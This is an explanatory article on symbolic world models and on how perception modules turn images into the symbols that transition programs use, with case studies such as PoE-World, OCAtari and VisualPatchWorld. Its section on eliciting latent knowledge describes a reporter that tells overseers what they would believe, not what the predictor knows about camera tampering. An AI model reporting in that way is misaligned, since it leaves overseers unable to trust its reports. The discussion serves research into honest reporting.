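# Perception modules and the ontology problem in symbolic world models

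## What is a symbolic world model, and which problem is it meant to avoid?

A world model predicts how the state of an environment changes after an action. An AI system can use it to test plans before acting, and choose the actions with the best predicted result. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares a world model to a snow globe, a miniature of reality that the system carries inside itself.

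This definition leaves open what a state consists of. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI that acts in physical surroundings, allows pixels, the internal features of a neural network, positions of objects, physical variables or symbols. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a robotics tutorial, allows the predictor to be a set of symbolic equations, a neural network or a video generator. In the best-known recent systems, a neural network learns the whole model from data, and the state is a long list of numbers inside the network whose meanings nobody chose. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that such learned states have no direct mapping to meaningful physical quantities, which limits their use in planning, control and safety verification.

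### States and programs that people can read

A symbolic world model represents a situation as a symbolic state, written *s*, which describes named objects, their attributes and their relations. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes this state as a typed record of named variables, such as counts, prices, positions and flags. Other researchers prefer predicates, which are symbols that are true or false of one or more objects, like on(cup, table). The model predicts with a transition program, written *f*, which is readable code that takes a symbolic state and an action and returns the next state. Here is one for a toy room with a key and a locked door, where everything is within reach.

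```python
def f(s, a):
    s = dict(s)
    if a == "take_key" and s["key_on_floor"]: s["has_key"], s["key_on_floor"] = True, False
    if a == "open_door" and s["has_key"]: s["door_open"] = True
    return s
```

The first line inside the function copies the state, and the next two contain the rules of the room. Suppose the key lies on the floor and the door is shut. The action `open_door` changes nothing, because `has_key` is false. After `take_key`, the same action opens the door. A reader can see that the program has no rules for dropping the key or shutting the door again, and can add them. If the lock sticks one time in ten, *f* can return a probability distribution over next states, with `door_open` true with probability 0.9. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) contains a longer program of this kind. Its state holds a grid, the agent's position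 and direction, and whatever the agent carries. The action "forward" moves the agent unless a wall or lava lies ahead.

In current research a large language model usually writes *f*, working from a plain-language description, as in *Agent2World* (2025), or from a record of what happened, as in *One Life to Learn* (2025). In *One Life to Learn*, detectors compare each state with the next, and a language model proposes a small law to explain each change they find. *Mind-Studio* (2026) builds such programs for old video games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, turning object states into program variables and dynamics into control flow, functions and numerical updates.

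Schwoebel and colleagues found that code can simulate a world over many steps more accurately than a neural network can. Their system accepts a program only if it parses, runs in a sandbox without violating conditions the user has declared and, optionally, passes review by a second model. On three small worlds with known rules, the accepted programs exactly reproduced all 24 simulations of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each next state directly reproduced none. If a predictor errs with probability ε at each step, about (1 − ε)^t of its simulations are still exact after *t* steps, so a 5 per cent error rate leaves roughly 36 per cent after 20 steps. A fixed program that matches the true rules stays exact. However, the acceptance checks establish that a program respects the declared conditions, not that its rules are correct. When a small language model wrote the code, the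 checks passed every program, although none got every branch of the rules right.

For people who worry about safety, a world model's legibility matters more than its accuracy. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the common approach in this line of work as moving the world model out of the language model's internal computation and into an artifact that people can inspect, replay and verify separately.

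The program *f* needs symbols as its input, and a camera delivers none. Something has to turn the raw observation *o*, which may be pixels or text, into a symbolic state. That component is the perception module, written *E*; some researchers call it the front-end or the grounding layer. The whole pipeline then has two steps:

```
s  = E(o)
s' = f(s, a)
```

Here *s'* is the predicted next state. The first step is a little more complicated in real systems. In *OPINE-World* (2026), which learns the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, the perception step receives the previous symbolic state as well as the new screen and returns a set of object records. The transition program, the planner and the verifier all use those records. Schwoebel and colleagues leave *E* out of their study and call perception "a separate concern".

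### The vault and the two reporters

The case for readable world models rests largely on a problem with unreadable ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and actuators that no person can operate it, so an AI system does. The core of the AI is a neural network, the predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the sequence of actions that this model scores highest.

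Some sequences score well only because a fake has replaced the diamond, or because someone has tampered with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after such tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, even though the predicted footage doesn't reveal it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such facts. Adding cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues consider it sensible, but they do not want to depend on it because a clever enough plan could defeat every camera, and the vault's owners would constantly have to stay ahead of their own security system.

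The report's preferred remedy is a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in hard cases. Whether it does depends on what it has learned to do, and the report contrasts two possibilities for what that is.

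The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into the variables that people use. Suppose the predictor has one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, checks which human category its location falls under, and answers accordingly. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the predicted footage and the actions would conclude, and ignores almost everything else inside the predictor.

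| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a flawless fake video feed | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can occur in the training data, because people cannot label the third correctly. The two reporters therefore get the same score in training, so training does not select for the honest one. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

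An ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that a model uses to describe the world. Ontology mismatch occurs when a machine's model divides the world up differently from the people who must understand it. The mismatch is mild when the machine represents points in space and people think of something as "inside the vault", because the conversion is obvious. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a predictor that works with atoms where people think of solid objects, or one that forecasts society by principles that never refer to individual persons. They worry most about messier mismatches, in which people would not recognise the machine's categories as abstractions of any kind.

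Mismatch makes the direct translator hard to obtain because the reporter must learn the translation. The translation gets longer as the predictor's variables become more numerous and less like human ones. The human simulator needs only a model of how people draw conclusions from footage, and that model stays the same size however large the predictor grows. For a large enough predictor, rewarding simple reporters during training therefore favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues found more hope in penalising computation time, since a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, but they could not show that this would always suffice. People cannot easily do the translating themselves either. If the best available model of the vault has no variable for "diamond", a person who receives that model cannot use it to label anything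 beyond the footage.

The problem is still open. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. If the evaluator would make a mistake anywhere outside the training conditions, training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and it does not cover methods that look inside the network. It also assumes that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, so the difficulty arises even without an ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues point out that a mismatch makes even the definition of honesty unclear, because a question may concern something that has no counterpart in the agent's model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested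 AI Predictor* (2026) is more hopeful and proposes training a system to state its latent variables in natural language, but it also acknowledges that eliciting latent knowledge "is not fully resolved".

### The appeal of a program, and the objection to it

A program whose variables are human concepts from the start seems to avoid this problem. To learn whether the toy model represents the door as open, one reads `door_open`, so there is apparently nothing to translate and no reporter to train. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an online explanation of one research programme, argues that reverse-engineering an arbitrary neural network will not be feasible and that building an understandable world model step by step would be easier. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* goes further and argues that access to a legible world model would also solve ELK. *Towards Guaranteed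 Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes proving safety properties relative to a world model that people can audit, possibly a probabilistic program written by a language model.

A symbolic world model's vocabulary is not automatically understandable to people. *Research Agenda* aims for a powerful, easily interpretable world model that stands on its own, but a reply in its discussion suggested that a search for the most compact description might settle on a language as alien to people as a neural network's. Schwoebel and colleagues avoid this by having a person declare the variables and rules in advance, which limits their approach to domains where someone can do so.

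Even if the vocabulary is human and the program is correct, one objection remains. We can read *f*, but *E*, which is usually a neural network, determines what the variables in *f* mean. Their names only help the reader, and renaming `has_key` to `x2` throughout the pipeline would leave every prediction unchanged. The rule *E* uses to set the variable to true is what connects it to a key in somebody's hand, and the five lines of *f* don't contain that rule.

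Suppose *E* has learned to set `has_key` to true whenever a hand holds something metal. The pipeline predicts correctly as long as the key is the only metal object in the room. If the agent picks up a metal spoon, *E* returns a state in which the agent has the key, and *f* predicts that the door will open. An auditor who reads *f* line by line finds no mistake, because *f* is correct about keys. The mistake is in what `has_key` has come to stand for. To find it, the auditor must work out which image features *E* responds to, which the readable program was supposed to make unnecessary.

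On this view, *E* has taken over the reporter's job of turning something people cannot read into statements in their own words. In the vault, the program would treat the diamond as safe whenever *E* returned that symbol. Schwoebel and colleagues concede something close to this about their own method. They write that verified code "does not so much remove that gap as relocate it", referring to the gap between a model and the environment it describes, and they place whatever error remains in the specification and in perception. The objection adds a claim about meaning, that the untranslated concepts of a neural network are there too.

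Defenders of the pipeline answer that *E* has a narrower task than the reporter in the vault. *E* must produce a fixed and fairly short list of symbols from one observation at a time, whereas the reporter must translate whatever a possibly superhuman predictor has worked out into human terms. People can also compare the symbols with the picture, at least when the picture is not misleading. Even if the claim that nothing is left to translate is false, a smaller translation problem in a known place may be a real gain. How much smaller it gets is largely an empirical question.

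Philosophy and cognitive science have a broader form of this worry. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning its human readers give them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would only ever get from one unknown sign to another. Harnad argued that many of his contemporaries badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the objects that symbols refer to when they proposed simply attaching "peripheral devices" to the symbol system so that it could see. He proposed grounding elementary symbols in learned feature detectors, with neural networks as a natural candidate, which sounds much like *E*. But he also held that the resulting system would have no autonomous symbolic module, whereas *f* is one.

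*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses that Harnad was concerned with intrinsic meaning. Researchers disagree about how much of his problem remains. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), the roboticist Luc Steels has argued that it is to some extent solved. An engineer who relies on the toy program doesn't need to settle that dispute, but she does need `has_key` to be true when, and only when, there is a key in the hand, even in rooms unlike those used to train or test *E*.

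## Where do the symbols come from in today's systems?

Most current systems that learn a readable transition program learn only *f*, not *E*. They get the symbolic state from a simulator or from an extractor written by hand for one particular game. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach unusually far, from simple grid worlds to two Atari games, and describes its input in enough detail to follow the system from the frame on the screen to the forecast.

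### PoE-World, from frame to forecast

In Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*, PoE-World gets its symbols from OCAtari, a separate piece of software that turns each frame into a list of objects. PoE-World never processes the pixels itself. Each object has a category such as `player` or `ladder`, a bounding box (the upright rectangle around it), and a horizontal and a vertical velocity.

Learning starts from a recording of less than a minute of play. In the recording for *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player demonstrates the basic movements but never scores a point. The system rewrites short stretches of the recording as text: which objects there are, which of them touch, which buttons the player pressed and what changed. A language model, GPT-4o, suggests reasons for each change, for instance that contact with a ladder sets the player's vertical velocity to −4. A second query turns each reason into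 a short Python function. Ten modules work in this way, each on a different aspect of the game, such as passive motion or the appearance and disappearance of objects. Here is one of the functions for *Montezuma's Revenge*, slightly shortened:

```python
def alter_player_objects(objects, action):
    if action == "FIRE":
        for player in objects.get_objs_by_obj_type("player"):
            for platform in objects.get_objs_by_obj_type("platform"):
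                if player.touches(platform):
                    player.velocity_y = RandomValues([-6])
                    break
    return objects
```

FIRE is the jump button, and a velocity of −6 is upward because Atari games measure vertical position downwards from the top of the screen. A player who presses FIRE while touching a platform therefore starts to rise. The system converts the function into a probability distribution, with most of the probability on −6 and a little on every other value. For attributes that the function does not set, such as horizontal velocity, all values are equally likely.

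Hundreds of such functions make up the world model, which runs to more than 4000 lines for *Montezuma's Revenge*. PoE-World combines them as a weighted product:

```
p(s[t+1] | s[1..t], a[1..t])  ∝  ∏_i  p_i(s[t+1] | s[1..t], a[1..t]) ^ θ_i
```

The left side is the probability of the next object list, given all the object lists and actions up to time *t*. On the right, *p_i* is the distribution from the *i*-th function, and *θ_i* is that function's weight, a single number. The sign ∏ means the system multiplies the weighted distributions together. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The products do not add up to 1, so the system divides them by their total. It does this separately for each attribute of each object, assuming that the attributes are independent of one another given the history. Without that assumption, it would have to add up the products for every possible arrangement of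 the screen.

Suppose a player's horizontal velocity can only be −2, 0 or 2. One function, with weight 1, gives probability 0.8 to −2 and 0.1 to each of the other values. Another, with weight 0.5, gives probability 0.8 to 0 and 0.1 to each of the others. Each probability is raised to the power of its function's weight, and the results are multiplied. The product is 0.8 × 0.1^0.5, or about 0.25, for −2; 0.1 × 0.8^0.5, or about 0.09, for 0; and 0.1 × 0.1^0.5, or about 0.03, for 2. Dividing each product by their total gives a forecast of 68 per cent for −2, 24 per cent for 0 and 8 per cent for 2. A function with weight 0 has no effect, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1.

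The system picks the weights that make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, and deletes functions whose weight falls below 0.01. It also learns hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes. One requires the bottom edge of a player on a platform to line up exactly with the platform's top edge. A planner then searches for actions that are predicted to reach the goal, and when what happens in the game differs from a prediction, the system updates its programs.

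Piriyakulkij and colleagues write *o*, for "observation", where the formula above has *s*. But their observation is already a list of named objects, so their mathematics does not cover perception.

The PoE-World paper compares its system with WorldCoder, an earlier system in which a language model writes a single program for the whole world, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error without a world model. It also introduces a variant of each game to test whether the learned rules carry over to new arrangements of familiar objects.

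| Method | Pong | Pong with three balls and three opponents | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Montezuma's Revenge*, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder, with PoE-World's planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21, so PoE-World still loses by about 21 to 9. But it needs at most 3000 steps of play, whereas PPO needs over a million to overtake it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a positive score means that the player has collected the key, which no other method managed. PoE-World's score of 100 does not reflect its failed attempts, though. The researchers ran the planner three times on each learned model, and only five of the nine attempts succeeded, or four of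 nine in the rearranged game. The learned rules were good enough to find the key in about half the attempts, even though they predicted the next object list correctly on only 31 per cent of random test frames from the original game.

### Who repaired the object list

All of these results depend on a correct object list. *PoE-World* explains in a footnote that "OCAtari does not reliably extract objects", so the researchers had to make custom changes for every game. This made it "infeasible to run on the full Atari suite", and they repaired the extractor by hand for the two games they had chosen. They made it detect every object in play and corrected the bounding boxes so that boxes touch when the objects in the game do.

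Much of the jump rule's meaning comes from this work. The rule's condition uses the category names `player` and `platform`, which come from the extractor, and the test `touches`, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues wrote and supplied to the language model. The language model worked out how these words combine into a law of the game, but people had already decided what the words refer to and adjusted the boxes until the words fitted. This helps an auditor, who can read the definition of `touches` as easily as the rule that uses it. However, someone has to repeat the work for the next game.

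*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) shows how people link symbols to what appears on a screen. It defines objects as small elements that the player can interact with, and treats most fixed scenery as background. Its software contains two extractors. One finds objects in the picture by colour and position. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the scores are the same shade of orange, so the extractor tells them apart by position. The other extractor reads the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which is about 50 times faster. To find out which byte holds what, the researchers had people and trained agents play the games while the colour-based extractor tracked the objects, and looked for bytes that changed along with the objects' positions. They also altered bytes and watched what happened on the screen.

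They then checked the memory-based extractor against the colour-based one, counting an object as correct if both placed its centre within five pixels. Agreement was close to 100 per cent for *Montezuma's Revenge*. This does not necessarily contradict the complaint in *PoE-World*, because the test accepted a box that was four pixels off, while PoE-World's constraint about feet and platforms needs an exact match. The test also covered only the seven classes that OCAtari then listed for the game: the player, the skull, the key, the rope, the barrier, the lives and the score. It left out platforms and ladders, on which PoE-World's rules for jumping and climbing depend, so somebody must have added them later.

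The two extractors in the comparison also use the name `Ghost` differently in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where ghosts sometimes blink and objects can overlap. The colour-based extractor uses it for a ghost that is visible in the frame, and the memory-based extractor uses it for a ghost that the game is keeping track of. When a trained agent played, the colour-based extractor confirmed only 61 per cent of the ghosts that the memory-based one reported, while the memory-based one reported 98 per cent of those that the colour-based one found. The memory-based meaning is better for prediction, since a ghost that blinks out can still catch the player, but a person who checks the object list against a screenshot would mark the hidden ghost as an error. Delfosse and colleagues knew of the difference and kept the hidden ghosts because they are useful for tracking. A reader of a transition program that mentions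 `Ghost` cannot tell from the code which meaning applies.

### Six sources of symbols

Other systems get their symbols from other sources. For the translation problem, the most important facts about each source are who chose the vocabulary and who or what decides that a symbol applies in a particular situation.

| Source of the symbols | Example systems | Who chose the vocabulary | Who or what decides that a symbol applies |
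|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | WorldCoder, *One Life to Learn* | The people who programmed or rebuilt the environment | The simulator's own variables |
| Game memory and hand-written tests | PoE-World, *Mind-Studio* | OCAtari's developers, with additions by each research team | Fixed formulas over memory bytes and bounding boxes |
| Classical vision code | OCAtari's colour-based extractor | OCAtari's developers | Readable rules about colour and position |
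| A network trained on labelled frames | PLANS | The designers of the benchmark | A neural network that has learned to reproduce the labels |
| A vision-language model (VLM) that answers yes-or-no questions | VisualPredicator | Researchers or a language model, in ordinary words | The VLM's answer |
| Propositions learned from images | STRIPS-WM | Nobody in advance | A neural network |

### Symbols from a simulator

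Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, represent a state as a set of objects, each with a name and a position. Doors also have fields for whether they are open and whether they are locked. They justify this choice by "the maturity of object detection" and by conventions in robot planning. In their first experiments, however, the environment supplies the objects, so no detector is used. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Minigrid, a set of small rooms with keys and doors. In their pseudocode, perception is a single call to a function named `CURRENTSTATE()`. The learning method requires the program to reproduce every transition the agent has recorded, and sends failures back to the language model for repair. A detector that mislabelled one door could therefore make a correct program look wrong. Tang and colleagues restrict themselves to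 "fully observed, deterministic, low-dimensional (symbolic) environments", and note that robot task planning often makes similar assumptions.

In such a world, the symbols always match the facts. The simulator checks the variable `open` to decide whether the agent may pass, so the door is open exactly when the variable is true. Much of the wider field uses worlds like this. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* gives examples that include websites that researchers model as finite-state machines (fixed lists of states with rules for moving between them) and games whose written rules a language model translates into Python. Computers already store these worlds as symbols, so success in them is no evidence that a system can get the right symbols from a camera in a kitchen.

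*One Life to Learn*, by Khan, Prasad and colleagues, describes access to an object-based state as a "common design assumption" of earlier work. In practice, according to the paper, such a state is easy to get only in simple environments like Minigrid, and Atari games offer one only because of separate projects like OCAtari. To study a richer world, the team rebuilt Crafter, an open-world survival game with zombies, tools and hunger, so that one structured record contains everything needed to compute the next state. The paper focuses on the rules of the world and leaves inferring the state from partial observations to others.

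Their results show that prediction remains difficult even when the symbols are perfect. They gave the model the true next state and several impossible ones, 7 to 11 candidates in all. The learned program ranked the true state first in 18.7 per cent of cases, against 10.8 per cent when they fitted the weights by PoE-World's method and 8.5 per cent for a random model. However, the learned program picked the better of two plans in all three planning scenarios. The symbols came straight from the game, so the prediction errors are due entirely to imperfect rules. Researchers call a true symbolic state read directly from a simulator an oracle state. Oracle states are right for measuring *f*, but they give no information about *E*.

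Once the object list is settled, someone must still choose the more abstract predicates used for planning. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents TheoryCoder, which starts with general predicates and abstract actions such as "move to" and uses a language model to write the Python code that connects them to a particular game. The system solved levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that people in this line of research "end up hand-designing the agent's hypothesis space separately for each evaluation domain". They write that their own contribution "does not remove this problem", although Python allows a much wider range of theories than the specialised language of an earlier system.

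### Symbols from memory, and what memory leaves out

*Mind-Studio*, which writes complete simulators of Atari games, takes its states from OCAtari's memory-based extractor, as PoE-World does. Its developers found that for *Montezuma's Revenge* the memory does not contain the edges of platforms, the points where a player can step onto a ladder, or the distance at which a skull kills. The game's code handles these without storing them as objects. So they added a "skill file" for each game that lists the object types, the legal actions and the fixed layout of the scene, including the coordinates of walls, which can come from screenshots.

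This extra vocabulary helps some models much more than others. The developers measured how often each model's program predicted the player's exact position one step ahead in unseen play. Without the skill file, accuracy fell from 46 to 24 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, from 35 to 14 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and only from 31 to 30 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The main comparison with PoE-World is less clear-cut. *Mind-Studio* reports that 48.7 per cent of its predictions were exact for the actions the player chose in *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 0.3 per cent for PoE-World. But both systems reached five of eight subgoals, and PoE-World ran without its own planner, which was too slow for the test. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the planner, *Mind-Studio*'s figure was zero.

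The eight subgoals are predicates that people wrote by hand. For example, the player has reached the foot of the ladder when the bottom of the player's box is within 8 pixels of the ladder's base. To count as having crossed the rope, the player must move at least 16 pixels sideways while touching it. Anyone can read these definitions and dispute them. The exact thresholds are also arbitrary, since no fact about ladders makes 8 pixels a more correct cutoff than 9.

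### Symbols from images

The colour-based extractor in OCAtari is classical vision code, which finds objects in an image using explicit rules. Simple rules are enough because Atari developers had few colours to work with and gave most objects fixed ones. The puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark have similarly simple graphics, and some agents write their own extraction code of this kind. Photographs lack this regularity, so systems for realistic images use neural networks.

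*PLANS* (Dang-Nhu, 2020) is an early example. It reconstructs from videos the program that an agent is following. This program describes the agent's behaviour, not the world, but the system's front-end is the same. Each frame becomes a list of named yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the way ahead is clear. People fix the list in advance, and a neural network learns to fill it in from labelled examples. A logical solver then looks for a program consistent with all the symbols.

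In Karel, a simple grid world, the network was reliable enough for this to work. In ViZDoom, a 3D shooting game, the network got at least one symbol wrong in the 25 demonstration videos for more than 99 per cent of the test programs. A solver that must satisfy every example cannot handle such errors, so Dang-Nhu discarded demonstrations in which the network had low confidence in any symbol. With this filter, PLANS outperformed earlier methods. The filter does not catch mistakes that the network makes with high confidence.

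A VLM removes the need for labelled examples. It receives the picture and a question for each predicate, such as whether the cup is on the table, and its answer becomes the truth value of on(cup, table). VisualPredicator, a robot-planning system that Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite as a possible complement to their own, works with predicates of this sort. The vocabulary is now as wide as ordinary language, and nobody has to patch an extractor for each new scene. But the words are now connected to the picture by a large neural network instead of code that a person can read.

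The remaining approach is to learn the symbols rather than prepare a vocabulary in advance. STRIPS-WM learns its propositions from images, and Ahmed and colleagues mention a 2021 system by Evans and others that learns logical rules from raw pixels. Some networks also learn to pick out objects without labels, though in Atari they long did worse than hand-written code. Delfosse and colleagues compared two of these networks with their memory-based extractor on seven games. On a measure that combines missed objects with false ones, the networks scored 31.5 and 77.3 out of 100, and the extractor scored 93.9. Learned propositions can capture distinctions no designer thought of, but they have no names, so anyone reading the resulting program must first work out what each one responds to in the images.

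## What goes wrong when the state is perceived and not given?

A correct transition program still makes wrong predictions if the perception module gives it a wrong state. In the room with the locked door, suppose the key lies in shadow and *E* returns `key_on_floor` as false. This is a value error, because the vocabulary has the right symbol but *E* gives it the wrong value. Now suppose someone leaves a toy key on the floor. The state has no variable for toys, so *E* must either leave the object out or report it as the key. Reporting it as the key is a category error, in which *E* puts a thing into the wrong category, often because the vocabulary has no right one.

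Value errors are easier to study than category errors. An experimenter with a simulator can compare the perceived state with the oracle state, variable by variable. But the oracle state usually has the same vocabulary as the program, so if that vocabulary lacks a category, the comparison won't reveal the error. Much of the evidence on value errors therefore comes from controlled experiments, while some of the clearest evidence on category errors comes from accidents.

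### The cost of images in four control tasks

In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai (2026) ran the same programs and planner on four simulated tasks, once from oracle state and once from images. In Two-room, an agent must get past walls to a target. In Reacher, a jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In PushT, a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a given position, and in Cube, a robot gripper must do the same with a cube. Each task had 50 starting positions, with a goal 25 steps ahead.

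The symbolic state is a short text that lists each object with its position, along with relations such as the distance between two objects and whether they are near each other. Three interchangeable extractors produce this text in the same format:

- The oracle reads the simulator's own variables.
- The vision tools are hand-written code, with a separate version for each task. They separate objects by colour, take the centre of each coloured patch as the object's position, work out its orientation from the patch's shape, and smooth the results over recent frames.
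- A VLM, Qwen3.5, looks at the frame and writes the description itself.

The system obtains the transition program by choosing among a few ready-made templates for each task. In PushT, for instance, one choice is whether the block has momentum or stops when the pusher does. The system runs short experiments in the simulator to see which template fits, then adjusts the template's constants to match recorded transitions. A planner then generates many candidate action sequences, predicts each result with the program, carries out the beginning of the best sequence and observes again. In some runs, MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the simulated tasks, checked the most promising 30 per cent of the plans before the planner chose.

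The table shows the percentage of the 50 attempts that succeeded. For comparison, it includes three neural world models (LeWM, DINO-WM and PLDM), which learn from images and predict in terms of their own internal features.

| State comes from | What scores the plans | Two-room | Reacher | PushT | Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Program | 96 | 72 | 22 | 86 | 69.0 |
| Images, vision tools | Program | 96 | 60 | 22 | 66 | 61.0 |
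| Oracle | Program, then engine | 100 | 100 | 96 | 84 | 95.0 |
| Images, vision tools | Program, then engine | 100 | 70 | 88 | 78 | 84.0 |
| Oracle | Engine only | 100 | 100 | 96 | 94 | 97.5 |
| Images | LeWM | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 | 85.8 |
| Images | DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 | 84.8 |
| Images | PLDM | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 | 79.5 |

Replacing oracle state with images lowered success by 8 points on average, while replacing the physics engine with the program lowered it by 28.5 points, so in this study imperfect rules did more damage than imperfect perception. The two effects are not independent, though. On PushT, the program handles contact so badly that it succeeds 22 per cent of the time with either source of state. When the engine checks the plans, success rises to 96 per cent from oracle state but only to 88 per cent from images, which shows that the program's bad rules had been masking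 the effect of perception errors.

Reacher shows this more strongly. The program tracks the angles of the arm's joints and calculates the fingertip's position from them. The vision tools detect the whole arm as a single patch of colour, and Bai found that the joint angles cannot be recovered from it. The tools' estimates of the fingertip and target positions were also typically off by about 0.12 and 0.13, although the task requires the fingertip to be within 0.05 of the target. The engine's checks raised success from 72 to 100 per cent with oracle state but only from 60 to 70 per cent with images, presumably because even an accurate simulation predicts the wrong result when it starts from the wrong arm position.

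In Cube, the vision tools found only two thirds of the objects, though they reported none that weren't there. Small errors in position also produced false predicates. In one frame that Bai shows, the cube lies 0.003 from its goal, so the oracle state marks the two as near each other. The vision tools put them 0.092 apart and mark them as not near, so a planner that relied on this predicate would conclude that the job was unfinished. The size of the gap between the oracle and vision versions on Cube is uncertain, however, because the difference between 86 and 66 per cent is ten attempts out of 50, and the oracle version averaged only 79.6 per cent over five sets of 50 starts.

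On PushT, the VLM usually named the objects correctly and got their rough relations right, but its positions were off by 236 pixels, compared with 1.8 for the vision tools. In one frame, the pusher's true coordinates were about (48, 308), and the VLM gave (42, 156). Bai judged these coordinates too unreliable for planning and did not use the VLM in any planning runs. The study therefore does not show how well a planner would do with a VLM's states, for example on tasks that need only relations.

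In every run, including those that planned from images, Bai had fitted the program to states read from the simulator. The 8-point loss therefore comes from using images while planning. The loss from learning from images is unknown and could well be larger. In Cube, a learner would have to fit its rules to recordings in which a third of the objects are missing, and it might change rules that were already right. Bai names learning from image-derived states as future work. This gap is common in the field. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes down rules in plain language whenever its predictions fail, and it too detects these failures by checking against the simulator's true state.

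The neural models average between 80 and 86 per cent from images, well above the program's 61. Bai treats these rows as a guide to how hard the tasks are, not as a fair comparison, because the neural models learned from images and the programs from simulator states. With the engine's help, the program reaches 84 per cent from images, but a robot in a real kitchen has no exact simulator of that kitchen. The gap on Reacher best shows the difficulty of using a readable vocabulary. LeWM succeeds 86 per cent of the time from images, so the images must contain most of the information the task requires. But a neural model can use any image features that predict well, whereas the program needs joint angles, which someone must write an extractor to find.

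### Relations that are only probably true

Bai's vision tools rely on clean colours. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, trained a neural network to read relations such as On(a, b) and LeftOf(a, b) from pictures of cluttered tabletops. They generated 10,047 scenes of three to ten objects each in a physics simulator, which also supplied the correct labels.

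Wu and Yu scored the network with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported relations that are true) and recall (the share of true relations that the network reports) and has a maximum of 1. On scenes it had not seen in training, the network scored 0.68 overall and only 0.52 for On, the relation that matters most for stacking. The network outputs a probability for each relation, and a cut-off turns that into true or false. With one cut-off for all relations, F1 was 0.28. Wu and Yu reached 0.68 by choosing a separate cut-off for each relation, 0.5 for On and 0.3 for LeftOf, CloseTo and Clear. So a state can list LeftOf(a, b) as true when the network gives it a probability below 0.5, because the lower cut-off gave the best score.

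Small error rates add up across a state. If a scene has 65 possible relations and the network gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole state is right is 0.99^65, or about 52 per cent. Wu and Yu point out that real relations depend on one another (an object cannot be clear while another is on top of it), so this calculation overstates the uncertainty.

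The planner still completed 90.7 per cent of 150 simulated stacking attempts, because the robot checks uncertain relations before acting on them. If a relation's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the plan depends on it, the robot first moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside. These extra actions improved success by 4.7 to 10 per cent, depending on the task.

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) applies a similar idea to a VLM in simulated homes. In one example, a robot must put a book on a shelf. A radio is visible behind its gripper, and the VLM reports that the robot is holding the book. A planner that accepts this answer sends the robot to the shelf empty-handed.

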